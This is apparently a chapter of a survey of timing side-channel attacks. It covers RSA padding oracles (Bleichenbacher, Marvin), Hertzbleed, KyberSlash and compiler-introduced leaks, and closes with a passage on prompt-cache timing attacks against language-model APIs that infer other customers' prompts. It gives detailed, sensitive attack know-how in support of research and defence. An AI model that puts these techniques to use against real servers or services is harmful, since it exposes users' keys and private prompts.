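Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to decrypt a message if the server reveals whether a block has valid padding. Let *c* be the recorded ciphertext and *m* the padded message inside it. The attacker needs only the public key (*N*, *e*) to multiply *m* by any chosen number *s*. They send *s*<sup>*e*</sup>*c* mod *N*, which the server decrypts to *sm* mod *N*.

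The product usually looks like random bytes, and the server rejects it. Once in a while it happens to start with 0 and 2 and has valid padding. If the modulus is *k* bytes long and *B* = 2<sup>8(*k*−2)</sup>, the attacker then knows that

2*B* ≤ *sm* − *rN* < 3*B*

where *r* is the number of times *N* has to be subtracted to leave the remainder. Solving for *m* gives

(2*B* + *rN*) / *s* ≤ *m* < (3*B* + *rN*) / *s*

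The attacker doesn't know *r*, but only some values are compatible with what they already know about *m*.

Here is one step with small numbers. Let *N* be 10,007 and *B* be 100, so that *m* must lie between 200 and 299. The attacker tries *s* = 34, 35, 36 and so on, and the server first accepts 170. Only two values of *r* are possible:

| *r* | Lower limit for *m* | Upper limit for *m* | Whole numbers left |
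|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,228 / 170 = 236.6 | 40,328 / 170 = 237.2 | 237 |
| 5 | 50,235 / 170 = 295.5 | 50,335 / 170 = 296.1 | 296 |

One accepted multiplier has reduced 100 candidates to two, 237 and 296. The server next accepts the multiplier 212. Multiplying 237 by 212 leaves a remainder of 209, which is in the valid range, but multiplying 296 by 212 leaves 2,710, which is outside it, so the message is 237.

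With a real key, the first accepted multipliers leave many separate intervals. Once only one interval remains, the attacker can choose multipliers that the server is much more likely to accept, and each success roughly halves the interval.

The early search uses most of the ciphertexts. For the usual key sizes, a random number starts with 0 and 2 about once in 65,000 tries, and the rest of the padding has to be valid too. In *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge*, García Escartín (2026) puts the chance that the rest is valid at 36% for a 1024-bit key, 60% for 2048 bits and 83% for 4096 bits. Bleichenbacher estimated that decrypting a message under a 1024-bit key would take about a million chosen ciphertexts, of which the halving accounts for only about 1%. Experiments with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. Later researchers improved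 the search, and Kario cites a 2012 result of as few as 3,800 for a 1024-bit key.

### From error messages to timing

In 1998 an attacker often didn't need to time anything, because SSL servers sent an alert when the padding was invalid. Hal Finney tested three servers for Bleichenbacher, and only one checked the whole message without revealing the result through its alerts.

Bleichenbacher's paper already described a timing version of the attack, against a server that decrypts a message, checks the padding, and verifies a signature only if the padding is valid. Messages with valid padding take longer by a full signature verification, so the attack is much easier than Kocher's, which depends on the duration of single multiplications.

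The designers of TLS responded by making the server continue the handshake after a padding error. The server replaces the message with a random value, and the handshake fails later, just as it would for a wrong but correctly padded secret. Kario notes that ROBOT, a survey published in 2018, found more than 20 implementations that got this wrong. He named the Marvin attack after another robot, the paranoid android in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

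### Leaks in five libraries

Kario tested OpenSSL, GnuTLS, NSS, M2Crypto and pyca/cryptography. NSS is the library in the Firefox browser, and the last two let Python programs use OpenSSL. In the table, an oracle call is one test of whether a ciphertext has valid padding, and each test may take many samples.

| Library | Signal | What Kario did |
|---|---|---|
| M2Crypto | 0.6 µs | Decrypted a message on a laptop with 163,000 oracle calls in about 9 hours |
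| pyca/cryptography | 7.5 µs | Decrypted a message on a desktop computer with a median of 163,000 oracle calls in just under 4 hours |
| NSS before version 3.61 | 5 µs | Detected the leak in a TLS server with 100 samples of each kind of ciphertext |
| NSS after a partial repair | 60 ns | Detected the leak, but not consistently with 400,000 samples of each kind |
| OpenSSL | Just under 30 ns | Detected the leak in a TLS server with 10,000 samples of each kind |

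Kario completed a decryption only with the two Python libraries. In both, invalid padding raised a Python exception, which takes a different amount of time from returning a message. Kario used 1024-bit keys and Bleichenbacher's original algorithm, and timed the decryption function directly on the same machine. In nine hours, M2Crypto can perform about 210 million decryptions at 155 µs each, or 1,300 per oracle call. An attacker using the same method over a network would have to send at least that many requests, though a newer algorithm would need far fewer oracle calls.

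For NSS and OpenSSL, Kario sent ciphertexts to a TLS server and timed its replies, but didn't go on to decrypt a message. The client and server ran on one computer. To reduce noise, Kario gave it a large heatsink, fixed the processor's speed, reserved four cores for the test and kept idle cores out of deep sleep. Allowing deeper sleep widened the 95% confidence interval for a timing difference from 0.22 to 3.23 µs. By the square rule, overcoming that much noise would take about 200 times as many samples. An attacker can configure their own computer this way but can't configure the server.

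The largest NSS leak came from an internal interface that either copied the decrypted message or returned an error. The GnuTLS leak probably came from a call to a debugging-only logging function. After the call was removed, Kario timed 34 million connections for each of 31 kinds of ciphertext and found no timing difference, with a margin of 2 ns either way. Such causes are hard to find by checking only the arithmetic, which is one reason Kario timed whole handshakes.

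### Why blinding did not help

The last multiplication removes the blinding and produces the real padded message. OpenSSL and NSS did this multiplication with general-purpose code for large numbers. Such code stores a number as a list of words, usually 64 bits each, and drops leading words that are zero to save time and memory. A 2048-bit number normally fills 32 words. If its top 64 bits are zero, it fills 31 or fewer, and converting it to bytes takes a little less time. The attacker learns from this that a secret number is short, as in Minerva and Raccoon.

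This information is harder to use than a padding error. With a 2048-bit key, a random multiplier makes the top 64 bits zero about once in 2<sup>64</sup> tries, so an attacker would practically never see the shorter time. Kario's test of OpenSSL included a block with 40 leading zero bytes, which a tester can easily produce by encrypting a chosen number. An attacker who can only multiply an unknown message has no easy way to produce such a block.

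With unusual key sizes, the top word is zero much more often. A 2049-bit key needs a 33rd word to hold one extra bit, and that word is zero in at least half of all results. With a 2056-bit key, the extra word holds eight bits and is zero in roughly one of every 128 to 256 results. Kario told OpenSSL's developers in July 2022 that a network attacker could most likely exploit the leak with keys of 2049 or 2056 bits, or if OpenSSL was compiled for 32-bit processors.

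These details matter for the best-known estimates of how long the attack takes. Red Hat, Kario's employer, says on its website about the flaw, *The Marvin Attack*, that an attacker on the same network switch could decrypt a message in a couple of hours if the server uses NSS and in a few days if it uses OpenSSL. Red Hat describes this as the worst case for the victim and says that the key size, among other things, is critical.

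The NSS figure is plausible for ordinary keys because the 5 µs leak directly revealed whether the padding was valid. At 0.86 ms per reply, 163,000 oracle calls with 100 samples each would take about four hours. The OpenSSL figure probably assumes one of the unusual configurations, and neither figure was measured in a completed attack.

To fix the problem, Kario wrote the last multiplication and the conversion to bytes as constant-time code, in about 200 lines of C. OpenSSL's developers released their fix in February 2023, more than two and a half years after Kario first reported the problem. In Kario's tests, any remaining timing difference was no larger than 10 ns.

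### Why paired tests work when samples are not independent

The box test and the Mann-Whitney test, which the Raccoon researchers preferred, both treat the samples in each set as independent draws from one distribution. Kario objects that the distribution of real response times often changes for a stretch of consecutive samples. In one run, samples from about 1,250 to 1,700 had a clearly different distribution from the others.

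A single slow spell affects hundreds of samples, but a test that assumes independence treats each of them as separate evidence. If slightly more requests of kind A than of kind B happen to fall in the slow spell, A appears slower by a statistically significant amount, and the test reports a leak that doesn't exist. Kario compares this to measuring temperatures in Phoenix in January and in Seattle in June, then concluding that Seattle is hotter. Spells can also hide a real difference, because response times vary much more between spells than between the two kinds of request.

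A paired test compares requests sent close together. Suppose *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the extra delay from conditions at the time of pair *i*, and *e*<sub>*i*</sub> and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> are the remaining jitter in its two samples:

A<sub>*i*</sub> = *a* + *u*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

B<sub>*i*</sub> = *b* + *u*<sub>*i*</sub> + *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

B<sub>*i*</sub> − A<sub>*i*</sub> = (*b* − *a*) + (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

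The shared delay *u*<sub>*i*</sub> cancels out, so it doesn't matter how similar conditions are from one pair to the next. The test only requires the differences *f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *e*<sub>*i*</sub> to be independent across pairs.

In this invented example, the server becomes about 40 µs slower after the fifth pair:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
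| A (µs) | 100 | 103 | 101 | 102 | 100 | 141 | 144 | 140 | 143 | 142 |
| B (µs) | 102 | 104 | 105 | 101 | 103 | 143 | 146 | 145 | 144 | 145 |
| Slower | B | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

The means are 121.6 and 123.8 µs. Each set has a standard deviation of about 22 µs, so an ordinary comparison of means has an uncertainty of nearly 10 µs and can't detect a difference of 2.2 µs. The sign test only counts that B was slower nine times out of ten. If A and B took equally long, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

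2 × (10 + 1) / 2<sup>10</sup> = 2.1%

This would count as a detection at the common 5% threshold. Kario repeats such tests many times and so prefers a threshold of about 0.001%, which requires more pairs. A split of 450 to 445 is no evidence, because chance produces a split at least as uneven 89% of the time.

Even with pairing, the sign test in Kario's first experiments showed a difference between identical requests in eight out of ten tests with 200,000 observations, although the threshold allowed only one false alarm in 10,000. The measuring program caused this by doing slightly different work to prepare each kind of request, which affected how soon the server answered. Kario tried to remove the effect afterwards with regression and other statistical methods, but failed.

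The solution was to generate all the requests beforehand, in random order, and write them to a file. The program then read and sent them one by one, always executing the same instructions, while a separate program recorded the packets. Kario matched response times to kinds of request only at the end, as in a double-blind trial. The excess false alarms disappeared. Kario also recommends including two identical kinds of request in every test, because any difference between their response times exposes a fault in the set-up.

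Dunsche and colleagues accept the objection to the box test but argue that it also applies to Kario's own tool, tlsfuzzer. In their simulations with positively correlated data, tlsfuzzer also reported leaks too often. One reason is that it runs four tests and reports a leak if any of them finds one, which can raise the false alarm rate to four times the chosen level. Another is that pairing cancels only delays that both requests share. If one pair's difference influences the next, the sign test also produces too many false alarms. Random order makes this influence less likely, but a tester still has to check for it.

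### Ten loop steps across six routers

According to Red Hat's website, paired tests detected differences of "a few CPU clock cycles" through six router hops. This refers to the ten extra loop steps, about 3 ns or ten processor cycles, that Kario detected across a city network. The single-step result came from a shorter path through one switch. A later Red Hat article mentions differences of single cycles over "the network" without distinguishing between the two paths.

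The detection is convincing. If the two loops had taken equally long, the sign test would have given a result this uneven about twice in a million trials. The size of the difference is less clear. Kario estimated the median difference at 3.0 ns, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 4 ns. The mean difference was 10.7 ns, with an interval from 7.9 to 13.8 ns, which doesn't include 3 ns. Something besides the ten steps may therefore have contributed, such as the processor mispredicting when the loop would end.

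An attacker also has to answer many yes-or-no questions, and Kario used 284 million measurements to answer one. Even the best 1024-bit attack needs 3,800 answers, so an attacker would need about a trillion samples for a signal of 3 ns. Collecting them at 1,000 requests per second would take 34 years.

By the square rule, a larger signal of 30 ns would need a hundredth as many samples, shortening the attack to about four months, assuming a key size that makes the leak usable. A signal of 5 µs, like the original leak in NSS, would need only about 100 samples per question. Noise from the RSA computation would raise that number. Kario's countdown server did almost no work, and the sign test became less sensitive once replies took around a millisecond. Still, decrypting a message from an old NSS server across a city looks plausible.

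Wrong answers also make the attack harder. If the attacker makes 163,000 queries and wrongly accepts one invalid block in 10,000, there will be about 16 false acceptances, and a single one can exclude the true message from the remaining range. Few blocks are accepted, so the attacker can guard against this with little extra work by measuring each accepted block again. Missing a valid block adds more work, since finding another during the early search may take 100,000 more queries.

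Forging a signature for a live TLS connection is harder still. The signature has to cover a random value that the client has just chosen, so the attacker must finish before the client gives up waiting. Red Hat expects that this would require attacking many servers in parallel. Decrypting recorded traffic has no such deadline, but Red Hat estimates that it requires at least tens of thousands of connections, which may show up in the server's logs.

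An attacker who already knows part of the message can recover the rest with even fewer queries. García Escartín's 2026 attack starts from the last three bytes and finds the rest bit by bit. Dividing the message by a suitable power of 2 modulo *N* moves the effect of the known low bits to the top of the result and the unknown part down. The attacker can then search offline for a multiplier that makes the result start with the bytes 0 and 2 if the next bit is 0, but not if it is 1.

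If the server reveals whether a block starts with 0 and 2, each query gives one bit, so a 2048-bit message would take roughly 2,000 queries. If it reveals only whether the whole padding is valid, García Escartín expects about four to six queries per bit. An attacker who doesn't know the last three bytes needs around 65,000 queries to find them. García Escartín tested the method with an old version of pyca/cryptography, using its error messages instead of timing.

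### Returning a false message instead of an error

Any program that calls a decryption function can leak the result through what it does next, even if the function runs in constant time. Kario therefore proposed implicit rejection, in which the function returns a made-up message instead of reporting a padding error.

A fresh random message, as in TLS, wouldn't work for a general-purpose function. An attacker could submit the same ciphertext twice and see whether the program behaved differently. The false message has to be unpredictable but always the same for a given ciphertext, so Kario derives it as follows:

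1. Hash the private exponent, and use the result as the key for a MAC over the ciphertext.
2. From that MAC, generate a false message and a length for it.
3. Decrypt the ciphertext and check the padding in constant time.
4. Return the real message if the padding is valid and the false one if it isn't, choosing and copying in constant time.

A random block occasionally has valid padding and decrypts to a meaningless message, so the attacker can't tell from a meaningless message whether the padding was valid or the message is false. But all servers that share a key must follow exactly the same procedure. If two of them generated different false messages for the same block, the attacker could compare their answers and identify the block as invalid.

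Implicit rejection is also difficult to test. The false messages vary in length, and a program may take longer to process a long message than a short one without revealing anything about the padding. A fair test must compare valid and invalid blocks that produce messages of the same length, and the tester needs the private key to find them. To rule out a leak, Red Hat asks for a confidence interval of around a nanosecond, which in practice takes at least a few million connections.

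OpenSSL's developers added implicit rejection to their main code in December 2022. It also protects the Python libraries, whose own earlier fixes had proved ineffective. But if a smartcard or hardware security module holds the private key, the software that talks to the device can't calculate the false message, so Red Hat's 2024 article warns that applications using such hardware may remain vulnerable. The article also reports that libgcrypt's developers had not been receptive to a fix. Red Hat audited the applications in its Linux distribution that decrypted this padding through OpenSSL and found none that did so safely.

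### Products still affected and the advice to drop the padding

Red Hat's list of affected products has more than 30 names, including Go, Node.js, Mbed TLS and Apple's cryptographic library. Two entries date from 2025, one for Ruby and one for Java, which had received a related update in January 2024. New cases appeared in 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53179 · Packagist · Web-Token/Jwt-Framework+1* (2026) describes a library for encrypted web tokens that returned the same result for every failure but did a different amount of work depending on where decryption failed. An attacker could increase the difference by sending a longer ciphertext. The developers fixed this with implicit rejection. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Rsa package* lists no fixed version of the `rsa` package for the Rust programming language.

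Two libraries that support RSA key exchange passed Red Hat's tests, each on at least one machine. For BearSSL, about 22 million rounds with 36 kinds of ciphertext showed no timing difference, with a margin of about ±0.5 ns. BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, passed with 17 million rounds and a margin of about 0.6 ns. These results show that careful code can keep the leak below what such a test detects on the processor tested.

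Kario and Red Hat nevertheless advise developers to stop using this padding for encryption and to treat implicit rejection as a last resort. For TLS servers, this means turning off RSA key exchange, which modern clients don't need. Other protocols can switch to OAEP, a newer padding, but this helps only if the library removes the blinding and converts the result to bytes in constant time. The leaks in OpenSSL's and NSS's large-number code affected every kind of RSA padding. James Manger showed in 2001 that an attacker who learns whether the first byte of an OAEP block is zero can decrypt a message with little more than one query per bit.

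## 2022 to 2026: Timing leaks in code meant to run in constant time

The repairs for Lucky Thirteen and the Marvin vulnerabilities relied on constant-time code, which executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is. Such code hides the secret only if the processor's clock speed does not depend on the data, each instruction takes equally long for all inputs, and the compiler preserves the structure the programmer wrote. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers recovered keys from software for which one of these conditions failed, in one case over a network.

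### Hertzbleed: data that change the clock speed

When all its cores are busy, a modern processor can exceed its long-term power limit for several seconds. It then lowers its clock speed, in steps of 100 MHz, until its power use stays near the limit. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues showed in *Hertzbleed* that the resulting speed depends on the data being processed. They ran the same shift instruction repeatedly on an Intel i7-9700 and changed only the number it shifted. The clock alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at 4.3 GHz when the number contained more 1 bits. Processing 1 bits takes slightly more power, and so does changing many bits from one operation to the next.

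The processor adjusts its speed according to its average power use over millions of cycles, so a single operation on a secret has no visible effect. An attacker therefore needs an input that makes one secret bit affect a long stretch of computation. Wang and colleagues found such inputs for SIKE, a key-exchange method then a candidate for protecting traffic against quantum computers. A SIKE server processes its 378-bit private key one bit at a time. An attacker who knows the first bits can construct a ciphertext that produces a zero if the next bit differs from the one before it. Almost everything the server calculates from that zero is also zero, so the processor uses less power, runs faster and finishes sooner. If the two bits are equal, the calculation proceeds normally.

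Wang and colleagues attacked two constant-time libraries from another machine on the same network, where the average round trip took 688 µs. They sent many copies of one ciphertext at once and measured the time until the last reply. They repeated this 400 times per bit, discarded outliers and took the median.

| | Cloudflare's CIRCL | Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 300 | 1,000 |
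| Median if the bits differ | At most 660.2 ms | At most 1,556 ms |
| Median if the bits are equal | At least 662.5 ms | At least 1,558 ms |
| Time to recover the key | 36 hours | 89 hours |

The attacker measured 364 bits and found the last 14 by trial and error. That takes at least about 44 million requests (364 × 400 × 300) for CIRCL and 146 million for PQCrypto-SIDH. A wrong bit prevents all later zeros, so the attacker went back after 40 bits in a row without a fast result. This happened once, in the attack on PQCrypto-SIDH.

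As with TPM-Fail, a signal of about 2 ms is large enough that an attack from farther away is conceivable. But the attacker times the last of hundreds of replies, and a single late packet spoils that measurement. Other work on the server would also affect its clock speed.

Mathematicians soon found ways to compute SIKE's secret keys without any timing, and SIKE is now deprecated, according to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*. The finding about processors still holds, because the leak came from the clock and the libraries' code was constant-time in the usual sense. SIKE was an unusually good target, since one bit could turn most of the computation into work on zeros, so the attack on it doesn't show how many other algorithms are vulnerable. *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, a 2023 follow-up by the same group, described the leak as coarse, noisy and difficult to exploit, but extended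 the attack to implementations of ECDSA and of Classic McEliece, another post-quantum method.

Cloudflare and Microsoft made their libraries check the points in a ciphertext before using them, which slowed decapsulation (recovering the shared key from a ciphertext) by 5% and 11%. Turning off the processor's boost mode stops the leak on most systems but makes them considerably slower. Intel and AMD did not plan to change their processors' microcode. Intel instead published guidance for developers of cryptographic software.

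### KyberSlash: a division that takes longer for some numbers

The US standards institute NIST chose a different method, Kyber, and standardised it as ML-KEM. One side encrypts a random 256-bit message with the other's public key, and both derive a shared key from that message. The official reference code avoided secret-dependent branches and memory accesses, but it divided secret numbers by 3,329.

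Adam Langley had run into slow divisions in 2013 while fixing the flaw behind Lucky Thirteen. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) recovered keys through two divisions in Kyber code. These had seemed harmless because the divisor never changes, and compilers normally replace division by a constant with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who inspected the compiled code would usually have found no division. But GCC, a common compiler, keeps the division if the programmer asks for small code, as developers for small devices often do.

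The first division turns decrypted numbers back into message bits. Kyber represents a 0 bit by a number near 0 and a 1 bit by a number near 1,665, modulo 3,329. To decode a number *t*, the program divides 2*t* + 1,664 by 3,329 and keeps the last bit of the result. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the division took 20 cycles longer once *t* reached 833, and the time changed by smaller amounts at two higher values of *t*.

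The private key consists of small numbers between −3 and 3. The attacker can choose a ciphertext for which one decrypted number is

*t* = 208 − 72*s* (mod 3,329)

where *s* is one number from the key. If *s* is 3, *t* is −8, which becomes 3,321, and the division is slow. For every other *s*, *t* lies between 64 and 424 and the division is fast. Replacing 72 with other values tests for the other possibilities.

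The second division is in a check that rejects improperly constructed ciphertexts. After decrypting a message, the server encrypts it again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. The attacker prepares a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages, depending on a number in the key. The randomness for the second encryption comes from a hash of the message, so the two messages lead to completely different numbers in hundreds of divisions. The attacker can try many pairs of messages beforehand and choose the pair with the largest difference in total division time.

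| Target | Where the attacker measured | Decapsulations | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 2, first division | Another process on the same processor | Up to 1.8 million | 10 of 10, in 2 to 4 hours |
| Cortex-M4 microcontroller, second division | The target's own cycle counter | 6,144 | 10 of 10, in 4 minutes |
| The same microcontroller | A second board on a serial cable | 24,576 | 10 of 10, in 20 minutes |
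| Cortex-A55 phone processor, second division | Cycle counts on the device | 36.9 million | 1 of 1 |

None of these attacks ran over a network. Bernstein and colleagues call the attack that used the second board "remote" because they define a local attacker as one who can run code on the target. But a short cable has far less jitter than a network, and they also slowed the target to 24 MHz, so each cycle lasted 42 ns.

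The earlier measurements allow a rough estimate of how long a network attack would take. On the Raspberry Pi, the slow division in the example takes 23 extra cycles, or about 26 ns. Crosby and colleagues needed 2,000 samples to detect 100 ns on a local network, so by the square rule 26 ns would take about 30,000. The smallest version of Kyber has 512 secret numbers, each with seven possible values, so three yes-or-no questions can identify each number. At 30,000 requests per question, the attack would need about 46 million requests, or five days at 100 per second. Like Raccoon, it requires one key to stay in use throughout.

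The developers of the reference code and of several libraries replaced the divisions. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports the same kind of flaw in HQC, another post-quantum method, and finds that the recommended replacement can be proved constant-time.

### How a compiler adds a branch

In June 2024, Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported a leak in Kyber code that contained neither a branch nor a division. The function turns each message bit into 0 or 1,665. Written with an `if`, it would take a different path for each value of the bit, so the programmers used a mask:

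```
mask   = -bit        (bit 0 gives 000...0, bit 1 gives 111...1)
result = mask & 1665
```

Computers store −1 as a row of 1 bits, so combining the mask with 1,665 gives 1,665 for a 1 bit and 0 for a 0 bit, with the same two instructions either way. But versions 15 to 18 of the compiler Clang could work out that the result has only two possible values. With some common settings they produced the machine code for this instead:

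```
if bit is 1:  result = 1665
otherwise:    result = 0
```

A whole decapsulation takes more than 100,000 cycles and runs this function once. Even so, according to Purnal's employer, PQShield, timing complete decapsulations was enough to recover a key in under ten minutes on a laptop. The attacking program ran on the same machine.

The Kyber developers moved the masking step to a separate source file so that Clang could no longer determine that the bit was always 0 or 1. This fails if the build process joins the files again, which a Mozilla developer expected to happen in Firefox, according to jschanck in *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*. In the discussion of Purnal's report, Daniel J. Bernstein recommended combining the bit with a variable that is always zero but declared as liable to change at any moment, so the compiler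 can't rely on its value. When another developer proposed reading this variable only once, before the loop, Bernstein objected that a compiler could then still test the secret bit and branch. He considered hand-written assembly code the surest protection, because no compiler optimises it.

Such leaks also occur outside Kyber. For *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and Clang for six types of processor. They ran each program with different keys and compared which instructions it executed and which memory it accessed. After excluding known leaks in the source code, they found secret-dependent branches in 429 of 5,716 compiled programs (7.5%) and secret-dependent memory accesses in 368 (6.4%). Leaks were more frequent in programs compiled for less common processors, such as RISC-V and MIPS. They were also more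 frequent with newer compilers, probably because these optimise more aggressively.

The affected libraries included HACL\*, whose source code has a formal proof that it is free of such leaks. The proof doesn't cover what a compiler does with that code. BearSSL was also affected, although it had passed Red Hat's RSA timing test. Schneider and colleagues didn't check whether an attacker could exploit what they found, so the percentages show how often the protection fails but not how many keys are at risk.

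### OpenSSL's advisories on signatures

In January 2025, OpenSSL's developers published an advisory on a timing leak that George Pantelakis and Alicja Kario of Red Hat found in ECDSA signing. According to *CVE-2024-13176* (Mraz, 2025), signing time changes by about 300 ns when the top word of the inverted nonce is zero. As with RSA keys of unusual sizes, the top word is zero often enough to matter only if it is partly filled. On the curve P-521, the top word holds nine bits, so it is zero about once in 512 signatures.

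Mraz writes that the flaw was rated Low because the attacker would need to be on the same computer or have "a very fast network connection with low latency". Earlier attacks support that rating. The attacker gets only one sample per nonce, and even on a local network a single sample is usually too noisy to reveal a 300 ns difference. The hint is also less useful than those in Minerva or TPM-Fail. It concerns the inverse of the nonce, which the signing equation multiplies by the private key, so the earlier lattice method doesn't apply directly.

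Two later cases concern SM2, a signature scheme for Chinese commercial cryptography, on 64-bit ARM processors. According to OpenSSL's description of the first, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-9231*, the reporter measured a signal that may allow remote key recovery but didn't attempt it over a network. Most TLS servers are unaffected because OpenSSL doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS. *OpenSSL ARM64 SM2 scalar multiplication timing side-channel (no CVE)* (Agarwal, May 2026) describes a leak in a loop that an earlier fix had left unchanged. Agarwal had sent the developers four demonstrations, and four days later they replied that they would treat the leak as an ordinary bug, without an entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

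### How developers test for leaks and rate them

Timing a program reveals only leaks that exceed the noise, so developers also trace how secrets move through it. One tool for this, TIMECOP, uses Valgrind, which warns when a program acts on uninitialized memory. TIMECOP marks secrets as uninitialized, so Valgrind reports any branch or memory address that depends on them. Bernstein and colleagues extended this check to divisions and ran it on nearly 1,300 implementations in 87 minutes. Since June 2024, a version of TIMECOP has run automatically on the machines that regularly benchmark a large public collection of cryptographic code. Because TIMECOP examines the compiled program, it catches leaks introduced by compilers, but only in the versions and paths that run.

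Formal methods cover every path through a program if people label the secrets correctly. While verifying a Kyber program, some of the KyberSlash researchers found the first division on secret data because a type checker rejected it. The checker missed the second because they had labelled the re-encrypted ciphertext as public. *FreeSBee* (2026) presents a compiler for constant-time code, calculates and compares the compiled program's shortest and longest possible running times, then applies a *t*-test to measured timings to check that any remaining variation is unrelated to secrets.

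These tools reveal whether a leak exists, and maintainers have to judge separately how serious it is. Their ratings vary widely:

| Leak | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clang's branch in Kyber, as part of the library liboqs | Key recovered on the same machine | 5.9 (Medium) |
| The same branch in the reference code | The same | 7.5 (High) |
| OpenSSL, ECDSA, 2025 | Signal of about 300 ns | Low |
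| OpenSSL, SM2, 2025 | Signal measured, no network attack attempted | Medium |
| OpenSSL, SM2, 2026 | Four demonstrations | Ordinary bug |

OSV's *CVE-2024-36405* and *CVE-2024-37880* (2024) contain the two scores for Clang's branch. Both entries class the flaw as exploitable over a network, although it was only demonstrated locally. The scores differ because only one entry lists the attack as complex. OpenSSL's developers, by contrast, said they lowered their ECDSA rating because a remote attacker could hardly measure the signal.

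PQShield advises developers to patch even when a timing leak looks too small to measure from outside the machine. An attacker on the same machine can watch the processor's caches, find out which branches the code takes, or slow the library down to make the timing difference larger.

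## 2024 to 2026: Timing attacks demonstrated on language-model services

Companies that run language models deliberately make their services answer some prompts much faster than others to save money. The differences can reach tens of milliseconds, while cryptographers try to remove differences of a few nanoseconds from code that handles secrets. A language-model service's response times can reveal what another customer wrote, though not cryptographic keys. On live services, researchers have used them to learn the topic of a conversation or whether a prompt matches a text the attacker already has. On laboratory servers, they have recovered whole prompts.

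### How a service answers a prompt

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt at once, then produces its answer one token at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending tokens as soon as they are ready, so anyone who can watch the connection can also see the timing of the model's output.

For each token, the model computes intermediate results that it needs again for every later token. They take up roughly 1 MB per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). These results depend only on the token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the service can keep the results from the first prompt in a prompt cache and skip that work for the second. The match has to start at the first token. "Translate this letter into Dutch" can reuse most of the work for "Translate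 this letter into French", but "Please translate this letter into French" can't reuse any of it.

A prompt cache shortens the time to first token. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports a time to first token of 149.6 ms for an uncached prompt of about 2,100 tokens and 32.8 ms for a cached one, measured on a laboratory server with an Nvidia A100 processor. Other optimizations speed up the later tokens, and these matter to an attacker observing another user's response as it arrives.

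### Testing 17 providers for shared caches

If all customers share one cache, a prompt from one customer speeds up similar prompts from the others. An attacker sends a prompt and limits the answer to one token, so the response time is the time to first token plus network travel time. A fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, so the attacker can use the cache to test guesses about other customers' prompts.

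In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, checked 17 live commercial providers for this leak. They controlled both the attacker's account and the victim's:

1. To time a miss, the attacker sends 5,000 random letters, a prompt that nobody else can have sent.
2. To time a hit, the victim sends another random prompt 1, 5 or 25 times. The attacker then sends a prompt that shares its first 95% and differs after that.
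3. The researchers collect 250 samples of each kind in random order and compare them with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

This test finds the moment at which the share of hits that have already come back exceeds the share of misses by the largest amount, *D*. If there is no cache, the probability of a gap at least that large is approximately

e<sup>−*nD*²</sup>

for *n* samples of each kind. Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and stricter limits when they ran several tests on one service. With 250 samples, *D* must therefore be at least 0.27, or 27 percentage points.

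They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers:

| Provider and model | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.90 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.77 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.00 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.84 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.71 |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.80 |
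| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.78 |

Average precision measures how well a single sample identifies a hit. It is the share of suspected hits that are actual hits, averaged over all possible thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.5 here, and a perfect attacker scores 1. The figure for Replicate comes from processing times that the service itself reported. Several other services included such times in their replies, but using them changed the average precision by 0.07 at most, so network jitter was not the attacker's main problem.

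Routing was a bigger obstacle, because a provider may spread requests over several servers, each with its own cache. Gu and colleagues sent one prompt 25 times to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. By the server's own clock, six replies took between 32 and 39 ms and the rest between 76 and 280 ms. If a real victim had sent a prompt to this model only once, the attacker's request would often have reached a server that had not cached it.

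The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared its cache only among users of the same organisation, and so did OpenAI for its chat model GPT-4o mini, as both companies stated in their documentation. DeepSeek's service reported that it had taken tokens from a cache, but the response times showed no difference, so the other providers without a detected cache may have had one too.

The audit also indicated that each token in OpenAI's embedding model depends only on earlier ones, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Only models with this design can reuse a matching beginning when the endings differ. This inference assumes that the model is a transformer, like other current language models.

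Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the results came out.

### From a match to an unknown prompt

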